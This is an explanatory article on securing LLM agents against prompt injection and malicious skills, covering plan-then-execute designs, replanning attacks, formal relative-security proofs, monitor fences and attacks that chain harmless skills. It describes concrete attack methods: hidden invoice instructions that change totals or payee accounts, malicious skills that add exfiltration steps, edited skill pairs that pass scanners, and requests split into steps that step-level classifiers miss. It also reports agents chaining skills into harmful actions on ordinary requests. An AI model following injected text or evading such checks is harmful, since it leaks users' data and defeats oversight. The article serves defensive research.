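Giving four open-weight models a short list of real skills cut the share of skill names they invented from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, no model recommended the correct skill for more than 16% of requests where one existed. Yuan and colleagues recommend that agents look up every name in an authenticated index before suggesting it. A lookup alone would fail once an attacker registered an invented name, so the index would also need to check publishers. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that marketplaces reserve the names models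 invent most often, although this would miss the many names that only one model produces.

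## What does fixing the plan first protect, and what does it leave open?

Marketplace checks miss some malicious skills, and an invoice containing malicious instructions never passes through a marketplace. Fixing the plan first limits the damage when such instructions reach the agent, because text that arrives after planning cannot add a step.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the more general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Del Rosario and colleagues compare the fixed plan to control-flow integrity, a protection in ordinary software that keeps a program on the paths its author wrote. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. Instructions hidden in an invoice could fool the model completely, and the agent would still have no step in which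 to carry them out.

### Steps and values

A fixed plan settles an agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order. It leaves open most of the data flow, the values that pass from one action to the next.

Suppose the invoice agent has committed to four steps: open this week's files, extract and add up the amounts, format the summary, and email it to the accountant. The accountant's address comes from the user's request. One supplier has hidden instructions in an invoice.

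| What the supplier wants | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent also emails the customer list to the supplier | Fails | No step opens the list or writes to the supplier |
| The agent deletes the other invoices | Fails | No step deletes anything |
| The total is £9,400 instead of £4,900 | Succeeds | The wrong amount is the output of an approved step |
| The summary gives a different account number for payment | Succeeds | The formatter copies the details it receives |
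| The email urges the accountant to pay today | Succeeds | The text of the email comes from earlier steps |

Del Rosario and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent summarises a company report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent follows its plan correctly and still delivers a phishing message.

A designer can limit the data flow by restricting what each step may return. In one design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model without tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most a hostile file can do is make that model wrongly count it as an invoice. If the extraction step could return only numbers, it would block the request to pay today but still pass on the false total.

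### How much a step allows

These results hold only if something other than the model enforces the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a familiar arrangement in which a planner passes its plan to a ReAct executor, but nothing forces the executor to follow it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs, so that, for example, it cannot send email while adding up amounts.

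Even an enforced plan may contain steps that permit too much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the plan-then-execute pattern to three of the ten applications they work through, and make a concession each time.

The first is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. Even if it commits to using only a search command and a move command, an injected instruction could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixes the commands but not the files they apply to.

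The next example is an agent that answers questions from a database. The model writes the query and the analysis code without seeing the data, so text planted in the database never reaches it. This also means the agent can't look at the results and decide that it needs another query.

An email and calendar assistant suits the pattern best, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a message says. The plan must still be flexible enough for requests such as telling the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, where the assistant doesn't know at the start how many emails to send or to whom. When the user asks for a reply to a message, the plan also includes a search of recent emails. A hostile message could redirect that search to confidential material and make the assistant hide the results inside its reply.

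The invoice plan has the same weakness if "open this week's files" lets the executor open any file. The customer list could then end up in the email to the accountant, but it still could not reach the supplier.

### When the planner reads the attacker's text

The guarantee covers text that arrives after planning, but not text the planner has already read, such as a passage the user pasted into the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

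Tool descriptions are another. *PlanGuard* (2026) proposes a separate planner that never sees retrieved content. It produces a reference set of actions

*S* = *P*(*I*, *T*),

where *I* is the user's instruction and *T* is the set of tool definitions, and the system compares each call the agent attempts with that set. A web page cannot influence *S*. A hostile definition in *T* can, for the same reason that one altered worker description could reshape a whole plan in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. ACE keeps installed tools out of its planner's sight, but their descriptions still decided which tool carried out a step.

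Skills are harder to keep out, because the planner reads them to learn what steps to take. A trusted person could reduce a tool's description to a name and a list of inputs without changing how the tool works, but a skill reduced that way would lose its instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case with a software engineering agent, the closest of their ten applications to a multi-skill agent. Their safest design removes all explanations and examples from third-party documentation, so the agent sees only a formal list of functions, with method names of perhaps 30 characters at most.

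If the planner reads a malicious mailer containing an instruction to send a copy of every message to an archive address, the plan gains a fifth step. Fixing the plan then helps the attacker, because nothing the agent reads later can remove that step, and the call that sends the copy passes a monitor that compares calls with the plan.

An agent could read each skill only after planning, at the relevant step and with only that step's tools available. This could work for the report formatter, which only arranges text. It would not work for the company's mailer if the plan is already to send the email and the mailer's instructions are to save a draft. This design protects the agent from skill authors to the extent that it stops skills from changing what the agent does, but users often install skills to make such changes. Letting only skills by trusted authors shape the plan avoids the problem,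 provided the user can tell which authors to trust.

This is consistent with the design-patterns paper, which recommends agents built for one application and says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. That concern applies to an agent that loads a skill for whatever job comes up, because such an agent is highly general-purpose.

### What replanning lets back in

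In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) study attacks on replanning in systems where an orchestrator assigns steps to several agents, some of them malicious. In one of their examples, a malicious coding agent reports that its step has failed and includes instructions in the report. The planner follows them and adds a step that runs a planted script.

Anticipating every failure doesn't preserve the original plan's protection, because a policy that allows every agent that might soon be needed allows almost anything. Writing a new policy after each failure, based on what the agents have reported, lets an attacker change the rules through a hostile report. Mallick and colleagues point out that rewriting the policy this way turns the system back into a ReAct agent.

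Their system, Kaer, restricts what a failure report can contain. An agent whose step fails picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives that reason with a set of permitted repairs. No other text from the agent reaches the planner. The planner can alter only the remaining steps, and the orchestrator rejects any new plan that breaks the policies set at the start. If the list had sixteen reasons, a malicious agent could influence the planner in only sixteen ways each time it reported a failure.

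The researchers compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which replans freely, and ControlValve, which replans only within the control flow allowed at the start. They used their own benchmark, Cintra, in which every task requires replanning. The table shows the share of attacks each system blocked.

| System | With GPT-5.6 Sol | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
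| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |

Without an attack, Kaer completed 64.3% and 65.7% of tasks with the two models, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. So an agent can replan and still keep most of the protection, at least on a benchmark that Kaer's designers wrote.

Most of the attacks that still beat Kaer used false results. An agent reported success but returned a bad output, which later steps used as data. Having a model check every output raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8% with both models, from 86.6% and 87.0%. That check relies on a model's judgement of untrusted text, so it can't guarantee that every bad output is caught.

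In the invoice task, a script that fails on one supplier's PDF could report only "unreadable file". The planner could then try another extraction tool or leave the file out. It could not learn that the file needs a password printed in the supplier's covering email, because the list of reasons has no entry for that.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

The arguments so far are informal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns them into definitions and proofs, which the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL has verified. The paper assumes that the plan is fixed before the agent reads any untrusted content, and that a runtime monitor, a program outside the model, allows or denies each tool call.

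It is hard to define a leak. The classical property of noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's secrets, is too strict. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would violate it just by doing its job. It is also too strict to call an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction, since an outsider who tricks the assistant into sending the calendar could have got it by asking for a meeting.

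Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages and only the user's secrets differ, σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other. If the attacker sees different things in the two runs, they leak the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. The agent *O* is relatively secure with respect to the reference *V* if

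*O* leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ *V* leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

for every pair of secrets, when both agents start with the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may need to write a different message to get the leak out of the reference.

In the Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model sends it. The agent is still relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference send the same calendar. In the Reset Code example, the agent also has a private reset code from another task, and the attacker injects an instruction to send that too. No message would make the reference send the code, so the agent is insecure.

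Relative security can hold even when an injection makes the agent leak more than the reference does. Suppose the reference lets an outsider guess a secret and reveals only whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The agent still meets the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would have distinguished them in the reference. It fails Dongol's stricter version, in which the attacker's substitute message cannot depend on the secrets.

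The gap matters when a model acts as a gatekeeper. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) replays recorded answers from a game in which players guard accounts with secret codes and the model decides whether a visitor has given the right one. A single 18-character input opened 43 accounts without their codes. If each account had held a private record, disclosing it would still have satisfied the basic definition, since an attacker could in principle have guessed each code. The disclosure would violate a stricter property from the second paper. Using ordinary program logic instead of the model to compare the codes fixes the problem.

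### Where to put the fence

In another of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email. Her agent has looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to put the account number in a web address on the attacker's site and fetch it. The plan doesn't include fetching anything, so the reference reveals nothing. The real agent is insecure because it can reveal the account number.

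The remedy is a fence, a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted content. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the attempt. By Dongol's fence theorem, every plan is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, does so at the first untrusted read, and never restores those tools.

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker may choose that schedule and what the model treats as an instruction. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must also eventually stop obeying injected instructions.

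The position of the fence decides whether it works. Dongol compares three plans that withdraw the sending tool at different points:

| Plan | Order of steps | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, withdraw tool | The secret, before the tool goes |
| Middle fence | Read email, withdraw tool, read secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early fence | Withdraw tool, read email | Nothing |

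An agent that withdraws its email tool only after it notices something suspicious in an invoice is using a late fence.

Agents that handle one item after another need the tool back for each new item. Restoring it while the earlier email is still in the model's context makes the leak possible again, so the agent must first start a new session that keeps nothing from untrusted content. In Claude Code, a loaded skill's text stays in context for the rest of the conversation, so the new session would also have to leave out the text of any skill the user doesn't trust.

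In the invoice task, the agent must read the invoices before it emails the total, so a fence on email at the first invoice would also block the accountant's message. This doesn't count as a failure under relative security, because the same monitor blocks the reference too, and by that standard even a monitor that refuses everything is secure.

Dongol's second paper examines a case of this kind from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. A bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well as the biller. A block on payments stops the theft but also leaves the bill unpaid. Allowing payments only to billers the user already knows would let the legitimate payment through and stop the attacker's, but an injection could still make the agent pay a known biller twice.

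### Approving a tool or a message

An approval lets the agent use a tool after untrusted content has arrived, so what the user approves matters. Suppose Alice reads a draft reply and approves it, and the monitor takes this as permission for the next email, whatever it contains. If the model obeys an injected instruction just after she approves, the injected email goes out with her private data. That email also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted to send.

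If the approval covers only the exact message, an injected call can at most send Alice's approved reply slightly early. Dongol proves this secure against an attacker who sees messages but not their timing, again provided the model can't follow injected instructions forever. An attacker who can also see the timing may learn from the early reply that the private data the injection tried to send was identical to the approved text.

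Limiting the number of emails has the same flaw as approving the tool. A limit of one email per task does not control which email is sent, and an injected one may go first. The limit is safe if the plan sends its own email before reading anything untrusted, but the invoice task cannot do this.

For the invoice agent, the user should approve the address and full text of the finished email. This stops an extra message to a stranger, but it stops a false total only if the user checks the total against the invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

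### Unwanted actions

Dongol's first paper deals only with leaks, so an injected payment that reveals nothing secret would pass. The second paper adds relative integrity, which requires that any sequence of actions the attacker can cause in the real agent is one the reference could also produce from the same trusted inputs.

Dongol illustrates the test with an agent that must pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An instruction to pay Mallory as well fails because the plan makes only one payment, and an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also fails. But an instruction to change the payee to Mallory passes, because an invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have made the reference pay her.

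The formal result thus divides the cases the same way as the table of the supplier's aims, and it also gives a reason for the division. A user who asks an agent to pay whatever an invoice says has already let whoever wrote the invoice choose the payee, and a forged invoice would redirect the payment without any hidden instruction. The remedy is a better plan, such as one that checks the account against the company's records.

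Some defences stop leaks without stopping unwanted actions:

| Defence | Prevents added leaks | Prevents added actions |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them later | No | No |
| Approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
| Approve the exact call | Yes, if timing is hidden | Yes |
| Allow fetches only from one listed address | Yes, in the case tested | No |

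The fetch rule stops the agent from sending a secret to the attacker's address, but an injection can still make it fetch the listed page when that fetch was not in the plan. These results come from very small model agents, which Dongol describes as litmus tests, not implementations of real products.

### What the proofs exclude

Dongol excludes several things from the theory, including planner errors and tool poisoning, where an attacker tampers with tool descriptions. The theory also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, since they have no fixed plan for a reference to run. That rules out ReAct agents and most of the coding agents for which people write skills.

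The first exclusion matters most here because the reference runs the same plan as the real agent. If a malicious mailer has already put a copying step into the plan, the reference sends the copy too, so the agent still satisfies relative security. Under the theorem, every plan is secure in the sense that later injections add no leaks to it, but the plan itself may still be unsafe to run.

The theory also doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine the attacker runs, or models whose obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's answers. A difference in the number of messages that reach the attacker can reveal information without counting as a leak under the theorem.

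The software around the agent has to meet further assumptions. The model must reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and refusals must have no effect that the attacker can see. Outsiders must also be unable to add content to trusted sources, which rules out a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations. A skill's bundled script could easily break the first assumption. If the monitor checks only the call that runs the script, and the script opens its own network connection, data can leave without a second call for the monitor to refuse.

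### What a fixed plan costs

A fixed plan can contain branches, so it can handle some tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. *SecPO* (2026) describes a user who wants an agent to check the rating of newly bought shoes and, if it is below 4.0, buy another pair for no more than $100. The rating was 3.2, and the agent bought a replacement. A planner could have written that condition into the plan beforehand.

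Branches give the attacker a little influence over control flow, since whoever controls the rating decides whether the agent buys more shoes. They can also leak private information. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent sends a 1 or a 0 depending on a model's answer about an untrusted text. Neither digit is secret, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the digit reveals something about those notes.

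Other tasks have too many possible branches to write down. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of fixing software, where each patch changes what the next failure looks like. It concludes that conditional plans are not a complete answer for either security or usefulness, and that agents in changing environments need a secure way to replan.

*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem. Its tasks are meant to require planning that adapts to what the agent finds, and each includes at least one helpful instruction in the material the agent reads. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), *AgentDyn* found that CaMeL, a system that turns the request into a fixed program, completed none of the tasks with any model tried, and that no attack succeeded.

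That zero probably overstates how much an agent loses by fixing its plan first. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, so missing policies could explain some of the failures. Of the 60 tasks, *AutoDojo* labels 18 as fully specified by the user's request, 30 as leaving only the action's parameters open, and 12 as leaving the action itself open. A fixed plan with blanks for values should in principle suit many of the 48 tasks in the first two groups, unless they need some adaptation that the labels don't capture.

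For comparison, *SecPO* trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections and left it free to replan. That version completed 43 of the 60 tasks (71.7%), the same number as the original model. This result and the fixed-plan result come from different studies and models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much a fixed plan reduces task completion. The trained model's resistance is also learned, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

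Replanning can cause problems even without an attacker. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web agents on 158 hard tasks and found that agents that wrote their plan once gave more consistent results than single agents that revised their plans as they worked. The agents that updated their plans often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked steps as finished too early.

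A fixed plan should do little harm to the invoice task as long as the files open, because the steps are the same whatever the invoices contain, and only the amounts change. If a PDF won't open, the agent can email an incomplete total with a note that one file is missing, and leave the user to deal with the supplier.

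## How can harmless steps add up to a harmful plan?

A fixed plan prevents later text from adding steps, but it doesn't prevent harm from the combination of steps already in the plan. Suppose the invoice agent fails to open a supplier's file, and the user asks it to send the software's support desk a full report on the failure. One skill reads the settings file, which contains the company's passwords. A second skill summarizes everything it receives in a report, and a third emails the report to the support desk. This sends the passwords outside the company, even though all three skills work as intended and no attacker wrote any part of the plan.

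*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of skills. An "environment loader" reads local settings, including keys and tokens, so that other programs can use them. A "webhook sender" posts whatever data it receives to an outside address. A reviewer who examines either skill alone has no reason to reject it, but together they can send the keys and tokens to that address. An attack is compositional when its harm comes from combining steps or skills that each look harmless.

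### Why two safe skills can make an unsafe pair

Zhou and colleagues treat a skill as a set of capabilities, and everything it can do as the ordered arrangements of those capabilities. A skill with two capabilities has four arrangements (each capability alone, and both in either order), so two such skills with no shared capabilities have eight in total. An agent with both skills has four capabilities, which allow 64 arrangements, and 56 of those combine capabilities from both skills. If all 64 are safe, each skill must be safe too. The converse doesn't hold, because a reviewer who clears each skill separately has checked only eight of the 64. This one-way implication is the paper's first theorem, and it follows almost immediately from the definitions.

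Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example. Let *u₁* be the ability to read passwords, *u₂* the ability to send data outside the company, and *f* the forbidden outcome in which outsiders have the passwords. A single rule says that *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*. Write cl(*A*) for everything an agent can reach from a set of abilities *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

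*f* ∉ cl({*u₁*}) and *f* ∉ cl({*u₂*}), but *f* ∈ cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}).

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied the same effect for decades under the name privilege escalation. The proof is still useful to auditors because removing an ability never makes a safe set unsafe, so a list of the smallest unsafe sets describes the whole boundary between safe and unsafe sets.

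Both proofs concern what an agent could do and assume that skills only add abilities. The company's mailer makes the invoice agent safer in practice by saving drafts for a person to approve, but it changes nothing in these models because the agent can still send email.

### Skills as a graph

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoSkill*, represent a collection of skills as a graph. Each skill has a set of inputs *I* and a set of outputs *O*, drawn from seven kinds such as files, messages and network data. An edge runs from skill *a* to skill *b* if *a* produces at least one kind of thing that *b* takes in. The edge's weight is the share of *b*'s inputs that *a* can supply:

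*w*(*a*, *b*) = |*O*(*a*) ∩ *I*(*b*)| / |*I*(*b*)|.

If the mailer takes a file and a configuration value, and the formatter supplies only a file, the weight is ½. A high weight means the two skills fit together well, but it doesn't indicate whether either is dangerous.

The danger comes from the whole path through the graph, which in the invoice example runs from the settings reader to the formatter to the mailer. Liu and colleagues call the first skill the source, the last one the terminal and anything between them a bridge. The same mailer is harmless at the end of a path that starts from a public price list. The graph helps auditors mainly by reducing their work. Twenty skills make 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, but a person needs to review only the paths that start at something sensitive and end in an outside or lasting effect.

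Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, add that the edges depend on the task. Two skills may have nothing to do with each other in one session and feed each other in the next. For a task context *h*, they write the risk of a path π as

*r*(π, *h*) = *a*(π, *h*) · *q*(π, *h*),

where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path and *q* is the probability of harm once it does. If the invoice agent follows the settings path in 10% of failure reports, and 30% of those reports contain a password, the risk is 3% per report. They also estimate the risk of a whole library with *N* paths and average path risk *r̄* as 1 − (1 − *r̄*)*ᴺ*. With 6,840 paths and an average risk of one in 10,000, that comes to about 50%. They present the formula as an approximation for keeping account of risk. The average is unlikely to stay constant as a library grows,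 because one task still follows only a few of the paths.

Some harms arise only when separate paths combine. Suppose one skill lists staff names by employee number and another lists salaries by employee number. Either list may be acceptable to share, but a third skill that joins them reveals what each person earns. Spera points out that a graph with edges between single items can't express this, because two items together reach only what each reaches separately. An edge with several starting points can express it, because it applies only when all of them are present. Among 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a dependency of this kind, so an audit that follows only single paths would miss a common structure.

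### How many pairs have the ingredients?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, counted risky pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They gave each skill a profile of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and handling credentials. They defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data over the network.

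More than half the skills (57.2%) matched a forbidden combination on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs the combined capabilities matched at least one forbidden combination. This count involves no attacker and shows only that two skills together would give an agent the capabilities in a forbidden combination.

Most of the matches were false alarms. The program that assigned capabilities searched for patterns in both code and prose, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handles credentials. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 matches, counting a match as real if both capabilities existed and the harm was plausible in some workflow. Based on the person's verdicts, an estimated 18.2% of all matches are real (95% interval 11.3 to 27.4%). One pair can match several combinations, so the share of risky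 pairs can differ from this rate. If a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of the pairs are risky.

By that estimate, if a user has ten skills like these, about two of the 45 possible pairs would be risky. The estimate depends on one reviewer's judgment, and that reviewer saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overturned one on which both models agreed. It also excludes the 869 skills that could do the harm alone, which may be the larger problem.

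### Whether agents put the pieces together

Harmless skills can produce a harmful plan only if an agent combines them. Xie and colleagues tested this with 150 cases in which one skill finds something and another acts on it, for example by changing permissions or scheduling a task. They counted a run as harmful only if the second skill acted on what the first had found. Across nine models, 35.9% of runs were harmful when the request told the agent to use both skills for this purpose. The rate was still 33.6% when the request described an ordinary task and did not ask for a harmful chain. Rates for individual models on the ordinary requests ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

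The paper contrasts these rates with 0% when the agent had only the finding skill and 1.4% when it had only the acting skill. That contrast is partly due to the definition of harm, which requires both a discovery and an action, while the finding skill can only read. The small difference between the two kinds of request is more informative. Most models that followed the chain when told to also followed it without being told.

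Wang and colleagues reached a different result with another kind of test. They asked six models to download a program and run it, varying only the skills in the system prompt. The models agreed in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, in 12 of 18 with two unrelated skills, and in 11 of 18 with the pair marked as dangerous for this task in the count. The models had no tools, so agreement means only that they said they would comply. The test found no sign that the dangerous pair made them more willing.

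Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that agents given harmful requests acted unsafely more often when they had relevant, harmless skills. They tested five models on requests from three benchmarks, with and without the three most relevant skills from a collection of harmless ones. The share of runs with an unsafe action was higher with the skills in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 10.3 percentage points on average. In a further comparison, the share was 53.4% with relevant skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length.

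The two findings are compatible if a skill's effect depends on the know-how it contributes. A request to download and run a program already contains the whole procedure, so a skill has nothing to add. But many of the benchmark requests take several steps, and a relevant skill tells the agent how to carry them out. This explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supplied three skills at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of combining skills from that of having one good skill. It also relied on users asking for something harmful, whereas Xie and colleagues' test used ordinary requests.

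### Passing on trust and approval

An agent can also mistake a skill's assessment for approval. Suppose the invoice agent has a skill that reviews the security of other skills, and its report states that a new currency converter looks safe. The agent may then install the converter without further checks, although the review skill had no authority to approve anything.

Xie and colleagues gave five models 401 opportunities each to install something harmful. On average, the models did so in 1.1% of cases without a review and in 83.9% of cases with a favourable report from a review skill. With that report, four of the five models installed it more than 96% of the time. The models relied heavily on a report that they could have questioned. The case doesn't quite fit the idea of harmless parts making a harmful whole, because the thing the agent installs is itself malicious and the review skill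 was wrong about it.

The researchers also had ten models decide on risky requests in areas such as finance and personnel. The models approved 15.7% of the requests when the context contained unrelated material, and 34.0% when an earlier skill had given advice that sounded favourable but carried no authority. They approved 27.0% when the context only described a related task and specified no advisory skill, so more than half of the 18-point increase occurred without any handover between skills. The "71.8%" in the abstract is the relative increase from 15.7% to 27.0%, a rise of 11.3 percentage points.

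### When somebody chooses or edits the skills

An attacker can deliberately put together a harmful combination of skills. Zhou and colleagues collected 4,000 public skills and defined eight harmful outcomes, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor. For each outcome, they chose 70 pairs of skills in which each skill supplied part of what was needed. They ran all 560 pairs in an isolated environment and counted a success only if the harmful outcome occurred.

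They then repeated the experiment with pairs chosen in other ways, and with pairs whose skills they had both rewritten to work together better. The task text in all these runs described only a harmless job.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Skills as published | Both skills edited |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary abilities | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Similarity to the harmful goal | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

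The lower left figure comes closest to measuring accidental harm, since nobody chose the skills for a purpose or changed them. It is low but not zero, and a user with many skills has many pairs in which harm could occur. The 17.0% figure applies when someone deliberately combines harmless skills into a harmful pair, as a person who publishes a ready-made collection could do.

Editing the skills raised the rate of harmful outcomes much further. When the task text also contained hints that helped connect the two skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the harmful outcome with 27.9% of the published pairs and 73.8% of the edited ones. Three skill scanners still passed between 92% and 97% of the edited skills. In one example, the researchers changed a log analyser so that it passed on the secrets it found in a form that its partner would send out. A skill with that change is "benign" only in the sense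 that a scanner did not flag it. The results for edited skills are better understood as evidence about malicious skills that split their work between two packages.

### When somebody describes the chain

CompoSkill changes the text an agent reads without changing its skills. Liu and colleagues took 76 jobs in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, and installed popular ClawHub skills that suited each job. For each job, they wrote one task for each of five threats, such as leaking data or gaining extra privileges, 380 in total. Each task has a clean version, one with injected text that names the skills to use, and one with injected text that describes only business steps. An attacker who knows the victim's profession but not the installed skills could use the last version. The researchers ran the tasks on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and Nanobot, with four models.

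They counted a chain as formed if the agent used the source, bridge and terminal skills and passed the same sensitive material through all of them. They counted the attack as successful only if the last step also did the harm, for example by sending the data. With injected text that named no skills, agents on Nanobot formed the chain in about 47% of runs and completed the harm in 29%, averaged over the four models. On OpenClaw the figures were 34% and 32%. Agents on OpenClaw formed fewer chains but completed the harm in nearly all of them, which suggests that the software around the model affects where an attack stops. Results also varied widely between models.

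A chain of steps that stops early may still have done damage. If the agent copies passwords into a report and the email then fails, the passwords remain in a file where they don't belong. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe after skills were added contained a forbidden action but did not reach the harmful goal.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent doing a routine check before a software release searches the web and finds instructions to collect the current configuration, put it into an audit format and send it to an outside team. The injected text already contains all three steps in order, and the agent only matches each step to a skill. This makes it hard to fully accept their argument that the text is only the delivery channel and that the harm comes from combining the skills. None of the paper's four research questions covers whether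 an agent with general file and email tools would have done the same. The experiment does show that an attacker needn't know the names of the skills, and that reviewing each skill alone gives no warning.

An agent with a fixed plan would resist this attack as long as its plan for the release check had no email step. Fixing the plan would not help with the ordinary requests in Xie and colleagues' test, because the plan can include the chain of steps from the start.

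### Short chains and long ones

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of chain length by running chains of two to six skills on Nanobot with one model, DeepSeek-V4. The table gives the average success rate across the five threats.

| Skills in the chain | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35.2% |
| 3 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 37.8% |
| 5 | 33.6% |
| 6 | 21.8% |

The decline after three skills makes sense, because every extra skill is another place where the agent can lose the data or stop. If 73% of attacks survived each extra skill, the success rate would fall from 55.4% to about 40%, 30% and 22%, which is roughly what the researchers measured. By the same reasoning, a chain of two skills should succeed more than 70% of the time, but it succeeded half as often as that. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bridge makes the handover look like routine work and puts the data into a form that the last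 skill accepts. Sending an audit report looks normal, unlike sending a settings file straight to a stranger. They did not test the two parts of this explanation separately.

Attack success rose from two skills to three for all five threats, so the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the main experiment, 45.6% of three-skill attacks succeeded against the same model on the same platform, ten points below the figure in the table. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Results from one model on one platform are also too narrow to support a general rule about length.

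An auditor who searches the graph only for direct handovers from a sensitive source to an outside terminal would miss the chains that worked best, because those pass through a formatter. Wang and colleagues' method of adding up capabilities avoids this problem because it marks the settings reader and the mailer as a risky pair whatever lies between them. But it ignores order and fit, which is partly why it raises so many false alarms.

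### A request that becomes a forbidden plan

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the harmful plan comes from the user's own request. The attacker is an employee with ordinary access whose only action is to submit one request, which an honest employee in a hurry could also have written.

One request is for a continuous feed of third-quarter customer account data to Power BI Cloud, Microsoft's reporting service, so that the board can see live figures on personal devices before a meeting. The planner breaks this into three steps: extract the customer records from the company's main database, reformat them for the reporting service, and publish them with a rule for refreshing them from outside. Each step is routine office work, but together they put personal data in an external workspace without the data protection agreement that company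 policy requires.

Ahad and colleagues measure how well such a plan hides from checks that look at one step at a time. Let *f꜀*(*Tᵢ*) be the danger score, from 0 to 1, that classifier *c* gives to step *Tᵢ*. The Fragmentation Score of a plan *P* is

FS(*P*) = 1 − max *f꜀*(*Tᵢ*),

where the maximum runs over all steps and all classifiers. Only the single most suspicious score counts. In the Power BI plan, neither of the two classifiers that determine the score flagged any of the three steps, so FS = 1. If one of them had given the publishing step a score of 0.6, FS would have been 0.4, and a check that blocks scores of 0.5 or more would have stopped the plan.

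The researchers tested 14 scenarios from finance, information security and personnel work. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b write the requests, with instructions to keep any harm out of the individual steps, and then write the plans. All 14 plans had a Fragmentation Score of 1, and ten (71%) counted as breaking policy. When the researchers wrote the requests themselves, the rate was 44%.

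Two language models determined which plans counted as the ten attacks. One had to rate the plan as a violation, and the other, called the Compositional Intent Verifier, had to call it unsafe and cite the clause it broke. The verifier is also the paper's proposed defence, so it detected all ten attacks by definition. For two of the ten, it gave a probability below 25% that the plan was unsafe. No real company system carried out any of the plans. The study is good evidence that a planner will write such plans on request, but 14 scenarios are too few to estimate how often.

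### Could a better step-level check help?

Ahad and colleagues state two theorems. The first is that a plan passes every step-level classifier with threshold τ exactly when FS(*P*) > 1 − τ, which is the definition of the score rearranged. The second is that when FS = 1 and the plan as a whole breaks policy, each step is safe although the plan is not. From this they conclude that no upgrade to a step-level classifier can close the gap.

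A plan with FS = 1 has escaped the classifiers in use, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it would escape all others. The score is calculated from the classifiers in use, so replacing one of them changes the scores and may lower FS.

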